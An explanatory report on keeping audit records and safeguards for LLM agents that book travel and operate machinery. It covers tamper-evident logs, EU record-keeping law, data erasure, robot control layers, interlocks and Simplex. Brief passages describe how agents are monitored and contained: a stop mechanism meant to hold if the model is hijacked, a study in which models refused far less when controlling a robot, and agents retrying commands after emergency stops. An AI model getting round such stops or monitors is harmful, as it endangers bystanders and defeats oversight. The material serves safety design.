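With the default half-life of 30 days, a fact saved with a confidence of 0.8 counts as 0.4 a month later, although the file hasn't changed. An investigator therefore has to calculate what the agent would have seen at the time, unless the harness saves the retrieved entries with each action.

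Springdrift's files are append-only in normal operation, but anyone with access to the disk could edit them. Springdrift also saves the files at intervals in Git, a version-control system that links saved versions with hashes, and can optionally send copies to another server. If someone else runs that server and rejects rewritten histories, its copy can serve as independent evidence of what the files contained.

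The running system had a more serious problem. Subordinate agents had a tool for asking a person a question, but their questions entered the main agent's input as if the operator had typed them, and the log showed them as ordinary user messages. An investigator would have attributed an agent's instructions to a person. A hash chain would not have helped, because the entries were already wrong when they were recorded. The main agent noticed the odd conversations and traced the cause, and Brady replaced the tool.

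The evidence comes from one operator running one copy of the system for 19 working days. Brady chose the published episodes as illustrations, did not test the system with individual parts removed, and calls the results anecdotal. The deployment produced 24,035 log entries, 3,797 tool calls and 4,835 safety decisions, which shows that a small system can keep such a log. It doesn't show that an outsider could use the log to answer a disputed question; someone like Mira would have to try it. Brady argues that people can't trust a long-lived agent whose decisions they can't reconstruct. That seems right for an agent with a payment card, but the deployment didn't test it.

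### What the provable-audit design proves

Sterling replaces part of this trust in the software with a proof. In Agentic Redux, the program that decides on the agents' proposals also writes the log. Each entry contains an identifier, the time, the proposed action and the outcome (approved, rejected or escalated to a person). If the program didn't approve the action, the entry also names the rule that stopped it and gives a reason.

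Under Sterling's audit theorem, every decision adds exactly one entry to the log, nothing else adds entries, and no entry ever changes. The log must therefore contain one approval followed by one rejection for the two agents that would overspend their shared budget. This holds whatever the models produce, even if an attacker writes the proposals. An auditor can also recompute the budget at any moment by applying the approved actions to the starting state, because the program that applies them always gives the same result for the same input.

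The guarantee depends on conditions that the proof doesn't establish:

- The real software behaves like the mathematical description.
- The harness reports outside facts correctly. If it records that a hotel accepted a payment when the hotel refused it, the log will preserve the error.
- Nobody changes the log by other means. The description contains no operation for editing an entry, but it also contains no administrator who opens the file in a text editor.

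A hash chain with a witness addresses the last condition, so the two methods complement each other. The proof also covers less than Mira needs, because the entry names the action and the rule but not the prompt, the memory or the model version. She could establish that the payment broke no rule and still not find out where the refund condition was lost. When a person settles an escalated case, the log records that decision in the same format, even if it breaks a rule.

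Sterling states that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, after extensive prompting, and reports catching errors in earlier versions. The central argument is simple enough to be plausible without the proofs, since only one program can write to the log and it writes once per decision. A company that wanted to rely on the theorem should still have someone else check it.

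### How much to record

Storage is a weak reason to record less. Springdrift's files took up 41.3 megabytes, and its models processed about 10.8 million tokens. At four characters per token, the full text of every prompt and reply would come to roughly 43 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. Storage would matter more for thousands of agents or for a robot's video.

Privacy is a better reason, because the prompts contain Tomas's need for a step-free room, Lena's messages and perhaps a passport number, and nobody can remove these from a log that can't be edited. To avoid this, Halo-record stores a fingerprint of each value with a redacted summary. It finds sensitive text by looking for common formats, so it should recognise a card number but could well miss "uses a wheelchair". Fingerprints also give little protection to short values, because anyone who suspects that a field contains "yes"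 or "no" can compute both fingerprints and compare them with the stored one.

The harness can instead put the sensitive text in a separate store and add a long random number to it before computing the fingerprint. The chain contains only the fingerprint. While the text and the number exist, Mira can prove that the text is genuine. If the team deletes both, the chain still passes its check, and nobody can recover the text from the fingerprint by guessing. Deleting them also removes part of Mira's evidence, so the team should decide beforehand which fields it can do without. Wang advises writing such a policy, including who may read the text and where copies may go, before anyone turns on prompt capture. The law may also set how long a company must keep a record.

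Reviewers' time is the tightest limit on checking, because one person can't read a busy agent's record as fast as the agent adds to it. Kuan told Zorz that the agent in July's attack on Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions over five days. At one action a minute, a person would need 12 days without sleep to read them. At the same rate, Springdrift's 24,035 entries would take 50 eight-hour days to read, though the agent had worked for only 19 days.

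Reading a random sample of entries is a good way to find mistakes that recur, but it will usually miss one that happens only once. If 1% of the entries contain the same kind of mistake, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one of Springdrift's 24,035 entries is bad, a sample of that size has about a 1.2% chance of including it. Lena's team could therefore have a person read every payment above a set amount and every action without a matching permission, and sample the rest. The team can record much more than anyone will read, as long as the fields are structured well enough for a program to pick out the entries that matter. A free-text log of the Graz booking might contain the same facts, but Mira would have to read it from the beginning to find them.

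## Meeting the legal duties to keep records

Accounting and data-protection law mainly determine how long Mira must keep the record of the Graz booking. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires logs only from systems it classes as high-risk, and booking hotels isn't one of the listed uses. Screening job applicants is a listed use, so the same harness would need logs that meet the Act's requirements if Mira's company used it for recruitment. If the agent moved the office's motorised wall, the rules for machinery would apply to the wall. They require fewer kinds of record than the AI Act but specify more exactly what to keep and for how long.

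### Logs for high-risk AI systems

The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. If Mira's company builds a recruitment agent and a hospital uses it to rank applicants, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

The company has to build in the logging. Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

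- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or a substantial modification of it;
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale;
- letting the deployer monitor how it operates.

The recording has to be automatic, so a spreadsheet that a recruiter fills in after each decision would not meet this requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the company's instructions for use must also explain, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

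The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The provider's duty comes from Article 19, which activemind.legal reproduces, and the deployer's from paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26*. Whoever runs the agent will probably control most of the logs, whether that is the company on its own servers or the hospital. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

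Six months is only the minimum time for keeping logs. A rejected applicant might complain after seven months, and a hospital that had deleted its logs as soon as the law allowed would have little evidence of how the agent ranked her.

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* lets authorities obtain the provider's logs through a reasoned request. These articles do not give the applicant access to the logs, but data-protection law gives her a right to see her own data.

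### What the Act leaves open

Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The aai-institute notes that developers of other systems have to work out what data to log from the risk assessment and the intended purpose.

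*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a person who did not really exercise oversight. The hospital's log might show that a recruiter approved a ranking, for example, but not that she saw only the top three names. Article 12 mentions none of this, so the paper offers an interpretation rather than a settled rule, though the deployer's duty to monitor the system gives it some support.

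The Act also doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident. An ordinary log can still be useful evidence, because an investigator can compare it with emails, backups and bank statements. The developer of a log-signing tool goes too far in arguing, in Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, that a log has no value as evidence if someone could alter it unnoticed. The warning is fair, though, when the company under investigation also controls the log. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit their weaknesses, but a hash chain with an outside witness mainly protects against tampering by the operator, so designers who want that protection have to choose it themselves.

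Technical standards should eventually fill some of these gaps. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging and human oversight, and the international draft ISO/IEC DIS 24970 covers logging by AI systems. As of April 2026, neither was finished, according to Help Net Security. A company that follows a European standard is legally presumed to comply, but only after the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. A supplier that advertises conformity with a draft cannot offer its customers that presumption.

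### Dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the standards were late. It did not change the four logging articles, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Many compliance guides written before July 2026 still give the old date.

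Some systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to that type and model only after its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

It is unclear how this exemption would apply to an agent with persistent memory. Two years of stored experience could change how the recruitment agent ranks people, even though nobody has redesigned it. The Omnibus refers to changes in design and does not mention accumulated memory. A provider that relies on the exemption should therefore keep enough records to show what has changed since the first sale.

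An authority can also require records to be kept for longer than six months. When one company supplies both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises that system, with exceptions that include regulated products and some uses in policing and finance. The European Union gave the AI Office the power to order such a company to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary for its assessment. The harness therefore needs a way to suspend automatic deletion.

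### Recording duties for machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex III contains two recording duties for control systems. Both require the manufacturer to design the machine so that the recording is possible.

The broader duty is to log interventions in the machine and the versions of its safety software uploaded after it went on sale. This log must remain available for five years after each upload. The narrower duty applies to machines designed for some autonomy whose behaviour or logic is "fully or partially self-evolving". They must record data on the decisions made by their safety software and keep it for one year after collection. Both sets of records serve only to demonstrate that the machine complies, when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation separately requires machinery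 to collect evidence of changes to its software, whether or not they were authorised.

Suppose the motorised wall has a sensor system that learns to recognise people, and the manufacturer updates it on 1 March 2027. The wall hits a visitor the same day. The version log must be kept until 1 March 2032, but the data on the system's decision only until 1 March 2028. If the visitor brings a claim in the summer of 2028, the manufacturer can still establish which software was running, but may no longer have the data that shows why the wall kept moving. A company that buys such a wall should ask for a contract that requires the decision data to be kept longer.

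The term "self-evolving" is also hard to apply to language models. A model with fixed weights does not obviously evolve, but an agent might if it stores experiences and acts on them later.

The Omnibus changed how these duties relate to the AI Act. Previously, high-risk AI in machinery would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation directly. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act under which most of the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French organisation that covers occupational risks, notes that the effect of these requirements will depend on what the Commission writes.

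The Commission has to reflect Articles 12 and 13 on logging and instructions, and Article 19 on providers' retention of logs, but it does not have to reflect Article 26. A factory that uses a high-risk machine may therefore have no equivalent duty to keep the logs it holds, although the hospital with the recruitment agent would have one.

The new rules may not apply to the booking assistant. They cover AI that is a machine or a safety component of one, and the Omnibus excludes AI used solely for convenience or automation unless its failure would endanger people. If the assistant only sends a request to open the wall, and a separate sensor reliably stops the wall when someone is in the way, the assistant is probably not a safety component. The law would then require records about the wall's safety software but not the prompt that led the assistant to move the wall, so keeping that prompt would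 be up to Lena's team.

### What an automated car must record

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed within a lane while the driver remains available to take over. It requires a data storage system that makes an entry when, for example:

- the automated system switches on or off;
- it asks the driver to take over;
- it starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre;
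- it begins a manoeuvre to bring the car to a safe stop;
- the car detects a collision or a severe failure.

Each entry records the event, its date and time, and the reason if required. Investigators can use these entries to establish whether the car or the driver was in control, but not why the car failed to recognise a stationary lorry, because the storage system doesn't have to keep the camera images or the software's reasoning.

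The regulation requires this small record to survive a crash of a specified severity and to remain retrievable without the car's main power supply. The manufacturer must also protect it against manipulation.

| Law | What triggers the duty | What to record | How long | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | A high-risk use, such as recruitment | Events relevant to risk, monitoring and operation | At least six months | Authorities, on a reasoned request |
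| Machinery Regulation, software log | Control systems of machinery generally | Interventions and versions of safety software | Five years after each upload | National authorities, on a reasoned request |
| Machinery Regulation, decision data | Self-evolving control systems with some autonomy | Data on safety-related decisions | One year after collection | National authorities, on a reasoned request |
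| UN Regulation 157 | An automated lane-keeping system | Changes of control, emergency manoeuvres, collisions and failures | No single period, and new entries replace the oldest when storage is full | Those whom national law allows, through a standard interface |

A designer can't apply the longest period in the table to every record. The five-year log contains software versions, which reveal little about anyone, but five years of an agent's prompts could contain a great deal about its users.

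### The robot event recorder

Winfield and Jirotka proposed a much fuller record in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. Without one, they argued, investigators would struggle to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and the public would be unlikely to trust robots.

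The proposal predates LLM agents, but it applies to them fairly well. For an agent that controls a robot, the internal state would include the prompt, the retrieved memories and the permission for the action. A recorder that stored only movements and camera images would show that the robot had turned left, but not that an outdated memory entry had caused the turn.

Later standards and laws have adopted parts of the idea. In 2022 Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues published a draft open standard for recorders in social robots. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, addresses the needs of accident investigators. The EU now requires new cars to have event data recorders, which store a few seconds of data around a crash. The laws compared above still require records of only selected events or decisions, while Winfield and Jirotka wanted a continuous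 record of the whole machine.

Continuous recording is also harder to justify outside an aircraft. A robot that films an office all day records everyone who walks past it. One solution is to keep overwriting a short buffer and save it only when something goes wrong, but this fails if nobody notices the problem before the buffer is overwritten. EU law protects privacy in car recorders by requiring anonymised data and forbidding the recorder to store anything that identifies the car or its owner. An agent's record is hard to anonymise because Mira needs to know who gave the permission.

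### Erasing personal data from a log

When Tomas left the team in June and asked the assistant to delete the information about his wheelchair, the harness removed it from the agent's memory, but it is still in the prompt saved in the log of his Vienna booking. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives him a right to erasure, with exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim.

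The company should therefore decide field by field what to keep. Accounting law may require it to keep the hotel's name, the date and the amount for years, but probably not a note about a wheelchair. That note is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. If nobody disputes the booking, the company will struggle to justify keeping the note.

For a high-risk system, Article 26 of the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless data-protection law provides otherwise, while the GDPR lets a company refuse erasure if another law obliges it to keep the data. Because each law makes an exception for the other, the practical solution is to log less. The AI Act requires logs to record events relevant to its three purposes, which don't necessarily include every word a person typed.

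Removing the note from a hash chain would break the chain, unless the harness stores the text separately and keeps only its fingerprint in the chain. Even then, deleting the prompt achieves little if the entry's other fields still contain "Tomas, accessible room". The chain should refer to him by a random code, with the list that links codes to people stored elsewhere.

Backups are the weak point of separate storage, because the text may survive in copies that nobody remembers. Encryption can deal with them:

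1. The harness encrypts Tomas's text with a key created for that purpose and stores the key in a separate service.
2. The encrypted text goes into the log, and from there into every backup.
3. When Tomas asks for erasure, the service deletes the key.
4. Every encrypted copy becomes unreadable at once, including those nobody can find.

The chain still passes its check, because the encrypted text hasn't changed. But if one key protects everything about Tomas, deleting it also destroys the payment details that accounting law requires. The harness therefore needs separate keys for information with different retention periods. Similarly, erasing Tomas's data from an entry that is also about Lena could destroy evidence that she needs. The method also fails if the key has a forgotten backup, if someone has exported the readable text, or if a future attack breaks the encryption. A regulator might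 not always accept deleting the key as full erasure.

The fingerprint that remains may itself be personal data. Under the GDPR, it is personal data if somebody could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. Hashing Tomas's email address doesn't prevent this, because anyone with the staff list can hash each address on it and look for a match. Other short values can also be guessed. At a billion guesses a second, finding a ten-digit phone number takes at most ten seconds. Even someone who never recovers the address could use identical fingerprints to follow the same person through the log.

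Even with a random number added before hashing, the company that holds the number can still match the fingerprint to Tomas. For this reason, the EU's data-protection authorities classed hashing in 2014 as pseudonymisation, which makes identification harder but does not make data anonymous. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal for everyone who receives it. An outside witness that holds only the latest fingerprint and has no realistic way to connect it to anybody may therefore hold no personal data, although Mira's company does.

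Once the company has deleted the text and the random number, it has a much stronger case for treating the fingerprint as anonymous. That case still isn't certain, because the time of the entry might match a hotel invoice with Tomas's name on it.

The deletion also needs its own log entry, which should give the date, the reason and the number of the affected entry without repeating the deleted text. Without this entry, an auditor who finds a fingerprint with no matching text can't tell whether the company honoured Tomas's request or destroyed evidence. If he had been in a dispute with the hotel in June, the company might have had grounds to keep the note until the dispute was settled. It would then have needed to restrict access to the note and set a date to review the decision, so that it did not keep the note indefinitely.

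## Adding the safeguards that physical equipment needs

A record of the wall's safety decisions helps investigators after the wall has hit someone, but preventing the accident takes other measures. Designers have to divide control of the machine among parts that work at very different speeds, and the mechanism that stops the machine must work without the agent. Memory, roles and records must also change, because a model that commands equipment always works from slightly old and incomplete information about it.

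### Control layers and an interrupted grasp

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* divides a robot's control into three layers, with an event monitor beside them.

| Part | What it does | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|
| System 2: the model and its harness | Interprets the request, chooses the next step and checks the result | Seconds to tens of seconds per decision with a frontier model |
| System 1: skills | Carry out one subtask, such as finding or grasping an object | About 5 to 200 updates a second for skills that control movement |
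| System 0: the body controller | Keeps the body stable and within its limits | About 50 to 1,000 updates a second |
| Event monitor | Watches the user, the body and the surroundings | At a high rate, whatever the model is doing |

The model can bypass the skills and send the body controller a target, such as a hand position. It can also write a short program to use in place of a skill. Either way, the body controller keeps running its own loop, so the robot stays upright while the model computes its next decision.

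Suppose a user asks for the red cup and has a change of mind while the robot's hand is closing on it:

1. The model plans to find, grasp, carry and place the cup. A skill finds it, and the harness records where and when.
2. The model calls the grasp skill, which sends targets to the body controller.
3. The user says, "Not the red cup, the blue one." The event monitor detects this and interrupts the model.
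4. The model requests that the grasp be cancelled, because it conflicts with the new goal. The body controller holds the arm steady.
5. The harness confirms that the arm has stopped in a position it can hold. Only then does it pass on another movement command.
6. The model requests new images and plans how to fetch the blue cup.

If a child had reached for the cup at step 3, the monitor would have applied a fixed rule and signaled the body controller to stop or slow the arm, without waiting for the model. People similarly have fast reactions that don't wait for deliberate thought. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a finding that people start to tighten their grip about 74 milliseconds after an object begins to slip.

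### Stops that work without the model

The event monitor may use fixed rules, a small vision-language model, or both. A small model might recognise a danger that no rule describes, but it might also miss one, so the last safeguard should be simpler. On the office's motorised wall, this safeguard could be a pressure-sensitive strip along the leading edge that cuts power to the motor and applies a brake. An emergency-stop button lets a person do the same.

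These mechanisms have to work when the model is slow, wrong or hijacked, and when the harness has crashed. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* places hard limits on force and speed below the harness for this reason. Sharing parts with the harness weakens this separation. If the monitor runs on the same computer as the harness and uses the same camera, one crash or one dirty lens can disable both.

A model's refusals are a poor substitute for an interlock. In a safety study that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites, six models refused 72% of requests when answering only in text, but refused in 18% of trials when controlling a real robot's hand.

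The agent must also be unable to restart the machine after an emergency stop. Agents often retry a failed command, which is dangerous if the command failed because someone was in the way. The harness should record the stop as the end of that command. A person who can see the wall should check that the way is clear before resetting the emergency stop, and releasing the button should not make the wall move.

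An interlock protects only against the dangers its designers anticipated. The pressure strip would not prevent the wall from closing gently across a fire exit. Preventing this requires another rule, which the wall's controller can enforce if it has a sensor for the exit.

### Simplex, and machines with no known safe state

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, an architecture for using a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify. It pairs that controller with a simple one that engineers can verify, and a switch that monitors the machine. The complex controller runs as long as the simple one could still bring the machine to safety, and the switch hands control to the simple one just before that stops being true.

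For the wall, the complex controller could include an LLM agent that chooses speeds and positions, while the simple controller only brakes. The switch hands over when the distance d to the nearest person satisfies

d ≤ vt + v²/(2a) + u(t + v/a) + m

Here v is the wall's speed, t the delay before braking starts, a the braking rate, u the person's walking speed and m a margin for sensor error. In an example with invented figures, a wall moving at 0.4 metres per second brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.02 seconds, and the margin is 5 centimetres. If people stand still, the switch need not hand over until someone is 16 centimetres away. If they may walk towards the wall at 1.6 metres per second, it has to hand over at about 1 metre.

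If the brake works and these assumptions hold, the wall will stop in time whatever the agent requests. But the guarantee depends on there being a safe state that the simple controller can reach. A stopped wall is usually safe, but if it is already pressing on someone, stopping maintains the pressure, and reversing might trap someone on the other side.

Other machines have no obvious safe state. A two-legged robot that freezes mid-step may fall, and a chemical reaction may overheat if its stirrer stops. Even a protective feature can be dangerous. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that some robot motors switch off their torque when they overheat, which could make an arm drop a pan of hot oil.

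The switch also responds only to what its sensors measure. It can keep a robot arm from hitting a person, but if the arm pours the wrong chemical with a normal movement, nothing will trigger a handover.

Where no safe fallback is known, engineers can sometimes build one into the hardware, such as a gripper that stays closed without power or a spring-closed valve. Otherwise, they should restrict the agent to tasks that have a fallback, or let a trained person control the risky step.

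### Who may command the equipment

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws rules from agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in Illinois. It advises developers to build physical limits into the agent's tools rather than rely on the agent to respect them, unless the equipment's firmware or control library already enforces those limits. The software should also accept only approved classes of command and limit the rate at which it accepts them.

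An agent needs exclusive control of an instrument before it moves anything, and an operator must be able to override the agent immediately. This requirement is stricter than the claims that keep two agents from paying the same bill, because two agents moving the same arm could break it. The facility's accelerator software marks hardware that a process is changing and blocks other automated processes from starting on it. Du and colleagues recommend another guard in the harness, since a model may issue several tool calls at once.

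They also prefer tools that perform a whole operation. An agent that needs an image at a certain spot should call one tool for it, rather than separately moving motors, opening a shutter and reading a detector. That leaves the agent fewer steps to put in the wrong order.

A remembered approval does not authorise the agent to open the wall, just as it does not authorise a hotel payment. Lena's permission should also depend on the state of the room, because she may have been thinking of an empty room when she gave it.

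For some equipment, software can test a command before the machine carries it out. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a system that Delley, Coller and colleagues built at Google. VERID maintains a digital twin, which is a software model of the laboratory's current state, and runs each block of commands on a copy of it. In one case, an agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulator rejected the move, and the agent used seven tips instead.

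A rehearsal in a digital twin can catch only errors that the twin simulates. VERID's simulator tracks volumes, positions and lids, but it did not predict that dye would settle at the bottom of a well.

### Remembering physical state

The harness has to store events separately from current states. "The cup was grasped" describes an event and stays true, but "the cup is held" can become false a second later without any message to correct the memory. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends recording when and how the robot obtained each observation. The harness also needs to store how uncertain the observation is and what should prompt a new one.

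| Stored statement | Source and time | Uncertainty | When to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper holds the blue cup | Force sensor, 14:02:10 | Grip is close to the minimum force | Before lifting, and after any jolt |
| The bowl is on the second shelf | Head camera, 13:40 | Within 2 cm, but partly hidden | Before reaching for it, or after someone enters the kitchen |
| The wrist camera is calibrated | Technician's test, 1 March | Within 1 mm | After a collision, a repair or a change of gripper |

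As with the hotel limit, a memory entry's age doesn't show whether the entry is still true. A bowl in a locked cabinet may stay there for a month, while someone may move a bowl on a shared table within a minute. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study in which robots' memory failed in changing surroundings mainly because it didn't replace outdated information, rather than because it lost the history. This finding rests on one study so far.

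Commands should also tolerate small changes in the scene, since the model's information is slightly out of date by the time the robot moves. "Place the cup on the shelf" still works if the shelf is 2 centimetres from its last recorded position, whereas a fixed set of joint angles may not.

For a short task, the harness can keep every observation in the prompt. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 92.1% of 800 simulated memory tasks this way, but each call took 18.3 seconds on average, and the simulator was paused during the call. A context window of 128,000 tokens holds only about three minutes of dense camera and other sensor data, so a robot that works all day has to store only some of its observations.

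### Images, descriptions and maps

In *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) created 53 tasks in a simulated office, photography studio, home and clinic to find out what robots should store. Each task has two phases. In the first, the robot follows a scripted tour and may see someone put a mug in a cabinet, or hear a user say which mug is theirs. The memory system doesn't receive the user's requests until later.

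In the second phase, the model starts with an empty context. It has to answer questions, such as which room a satchel is in, and plan actions, such as fetching the orange mug. The robot carries out the whole plan without returning any new observations, so the model can't make up for a gap in memory by opening every cabinet. A task counts as solved only if the model gets every request in the task right.

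| What the memory held | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 of 53 |
| Text records | 39% |
| Text records and written descriptions of the images | 56–60% |
| Text records and the images themselves | 70% |
| Text records, images and scene graphs | 75% |
| All the necessary facts, written by hand | 53 of 53 |

The percentages are for Gemini 3.7 Flash, averaged over five ways of organising the memory and three runs. A scene graph lists objects with their positions and relations, such as "on the shelf" or "inside the drawer". It helped most clearly with questions about how things were arranged and with objects a user had pointed out.

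Raising the limit on description length from 64 to 1,024 tokens increased success by only four percentage points. A description has to leave out details before anyone knows what the user will ask, whereas an image still shows details such as the mug's colour. Generating the descriptions also raised the model's cost of building the memory from $9.30 to between $11.08 and $12.09 per 1,000 steps, excluding storage.

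Images and scene graphs together gave the best results with all three models in the study. Images alone beat the longest descriptions with Gemini and GPT 5.6 Sol, but not with GLM 5.3 Flash. When a model chose which images to keep by reading only the text records, it kept 8–55% of the images, depending on the memory system, and success fell with every system.

Images had an advantage partly because the study deliberately left colour and texture out of the text records. The simulator also supplied exact object positions for the scene graphs, which a real robot would have to estimate. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the method on a physical robot only twice, using a hand-labelled map, and it succeeded both times.

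The test isolates memory by not letting the robot look again, but a real robot should usually look before it reaches for something. Stored images are most valuable when the evidence is gone, such as when a user asks for the fruit that was beside a can the robot has since thrown away.

### Checking what happened

Suppose the robot now tries to grasp the blue cup. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* separates four questions about the result, and the harness needs different evidence for each.

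| Question | Evidence | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the robot accept the request? | The controller's reply | It accepted the grasp command |
| Has the movement ended? | Joint speeds and the skill's final status | The arm has stopped, and the skill reports success |
| Did the physical effect occur? | A camera or force sensor | The wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf |
| Does the result meet the user's intention? | The request, compared with the scene | The blue cup is not on the dining table |

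The skill carried out the model's command exactly, but the grasp missed because the cup's handle hid the point where the fingers should have closed. The model should view the cup from another side and try a different grasp.

Sometimes the harness can't determine the answer to the second question. If a command to dispense 5 millilitres of acid times out, the machine may or may not have dispensed it, and repeating the command could bring the total to 10. The harness should query the controller about that command and check the beaker before trying again. Designers can reduce the danger by giving commands a fixed end point, since "open the wall to 2 metres" is much safer to repeat than "open the wall another metre".

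A successful grasp can still spoil the next step, for example if the fingers cover the end of a plug that the robot has to insert. Each skill's definition should therefore list the conditions the skill needs at the start and the state it leaves behind.

A robot may not work at all without checks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an experiment in which a navigation system almost never succeeded after researchers removed the component that verified results, even though the model stayed the same. Like any reviewer, the checking component needs its own evidence, such as a force reading.

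Too many false alarms can make a check useless. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a calculation in which every alarm stops the robot and someone resets the scene. Even an idealised failure detector took more time than it saved once its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0–3.3%. That limit applies when the goal is to save time on failed tasks. It is reasonable to accept many more unnecessary stops to protect people from injury.

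### What the action record must add

The basic record of an agent's input, memory, authority and request doesn't show what a machine did. The table lists the extra fields for a hypothetical movement of the wall.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Command, with units | Move to 2.00 m from the west end, at no more than 0.20 m/s |
| Calibration and versions | Position sensor calibrated on 3 March, error up to 1 cm; controller version 4.2 |
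| Readings at the start | 14:02:03.10: wall at 3.50 m, nobody detected |
| Readings at the end | 14:02:06.35: wall at 2.85 m, edge strip pressed |
| Clocks | Controller and camera agree to within 5 milliseconds |
| Final status | Stopped by the edge strip, target not reached |
| Interventions | Receptionist removed a chair and reset the wall at 14:09 |

Without the units, "2.00" could mean 2 metres or 2 millimetres, and without "from the west end" it could be measured from either end. The record also needs the calibration in use at the time, because a later calibration may convert the same raw signal into a different position.

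Synchronised clocks establish the order of events. Suppose the camera shows a visitor entering the gap at 14:02:03.30, 0.2 seconds after the wall started. If the camera's and wall's clocks could differ by half a second, the visitor may have entered before the wall started, and the reading "nobody detected" may have been wrong. VERID puts its data on a common clock. Delley and colleagues describe snapshots of the digital twin before, during and after each block of commands, together with video and instrument readings. A separate log links each line of the agent's code to the hardware commands and video frames that followed.

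The record should include human interventions, because otherwise a run that a person rescued looks like one the agent completed alone. Recording them also shows when someone has moved an object and the agent's memory of its location is out of date.

A fast controller produces more data than most teams will keep. An arm with seven joints that records three 4-byte values per joint 1,000 times a second produces about 7 gigabytes a day. The controller can save the full data from just before and after each stop, as car event recorders do around a crash, and only summaries of the rest.

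An execution gate that can't write to its log should refuse to start a movement, just as it should refuse a payment. But it must never delay stopping the equipment because the log is full.

### The Model Hardware Standard

An agent also has to find out which commands a machine accepts and within what limits. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of a shared format for this, the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute. It works as follows:

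1. A driver, which is software that connects a computer to a device, translates simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature".
2. The device's users add facts that its code may not contain, such as the weight of a robot arm. They can write these in ordinary language or answer an agent's questions.
3. The driver generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits will apply.
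4. The agent reads the file and operates the device through MCP, the command line or a program.

The last option lets a device run faster than a model could direct it step by step. In one test, Anthropic's model Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and observed the beam through a camera, then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

MHS works with any model, but not yet with hardware that lacks a programming interface. It is available to selected laboratories and manufacturers, and Anthropic plans to make it open source. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Tests New Way For Claude To Work With Robots* reports that the company declined to give a timeline. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that MHS launched without a public schema or governance model. This makes it hard for outsiders to check how the drivers enforce their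 limits.

A standard format doesn't make the limits correct. If someone enters the wrong weight for an arm, every agent that reads the file will use it. A limit that exists only in the driver won't restrict commands that reach the machine by another route, such as the manufacturer's app. A script that aligns a laser needs its own stopping conditions, in case someone has moved a mirror.

There is little published evidence that MHS works as a safeguard. Digital Trends reports that in a test at Carnegie Mellon University, MHS blocked six deliberately induced faults before any hardware moved. Even if those six were a random sample of possible faults, the result would be compatible with MHS missing up to 39% of possible faults. Zhu and Cai treat previews of this kind as good evidence that a design exists and of what its developers disclose, but not of independent replication or durability.

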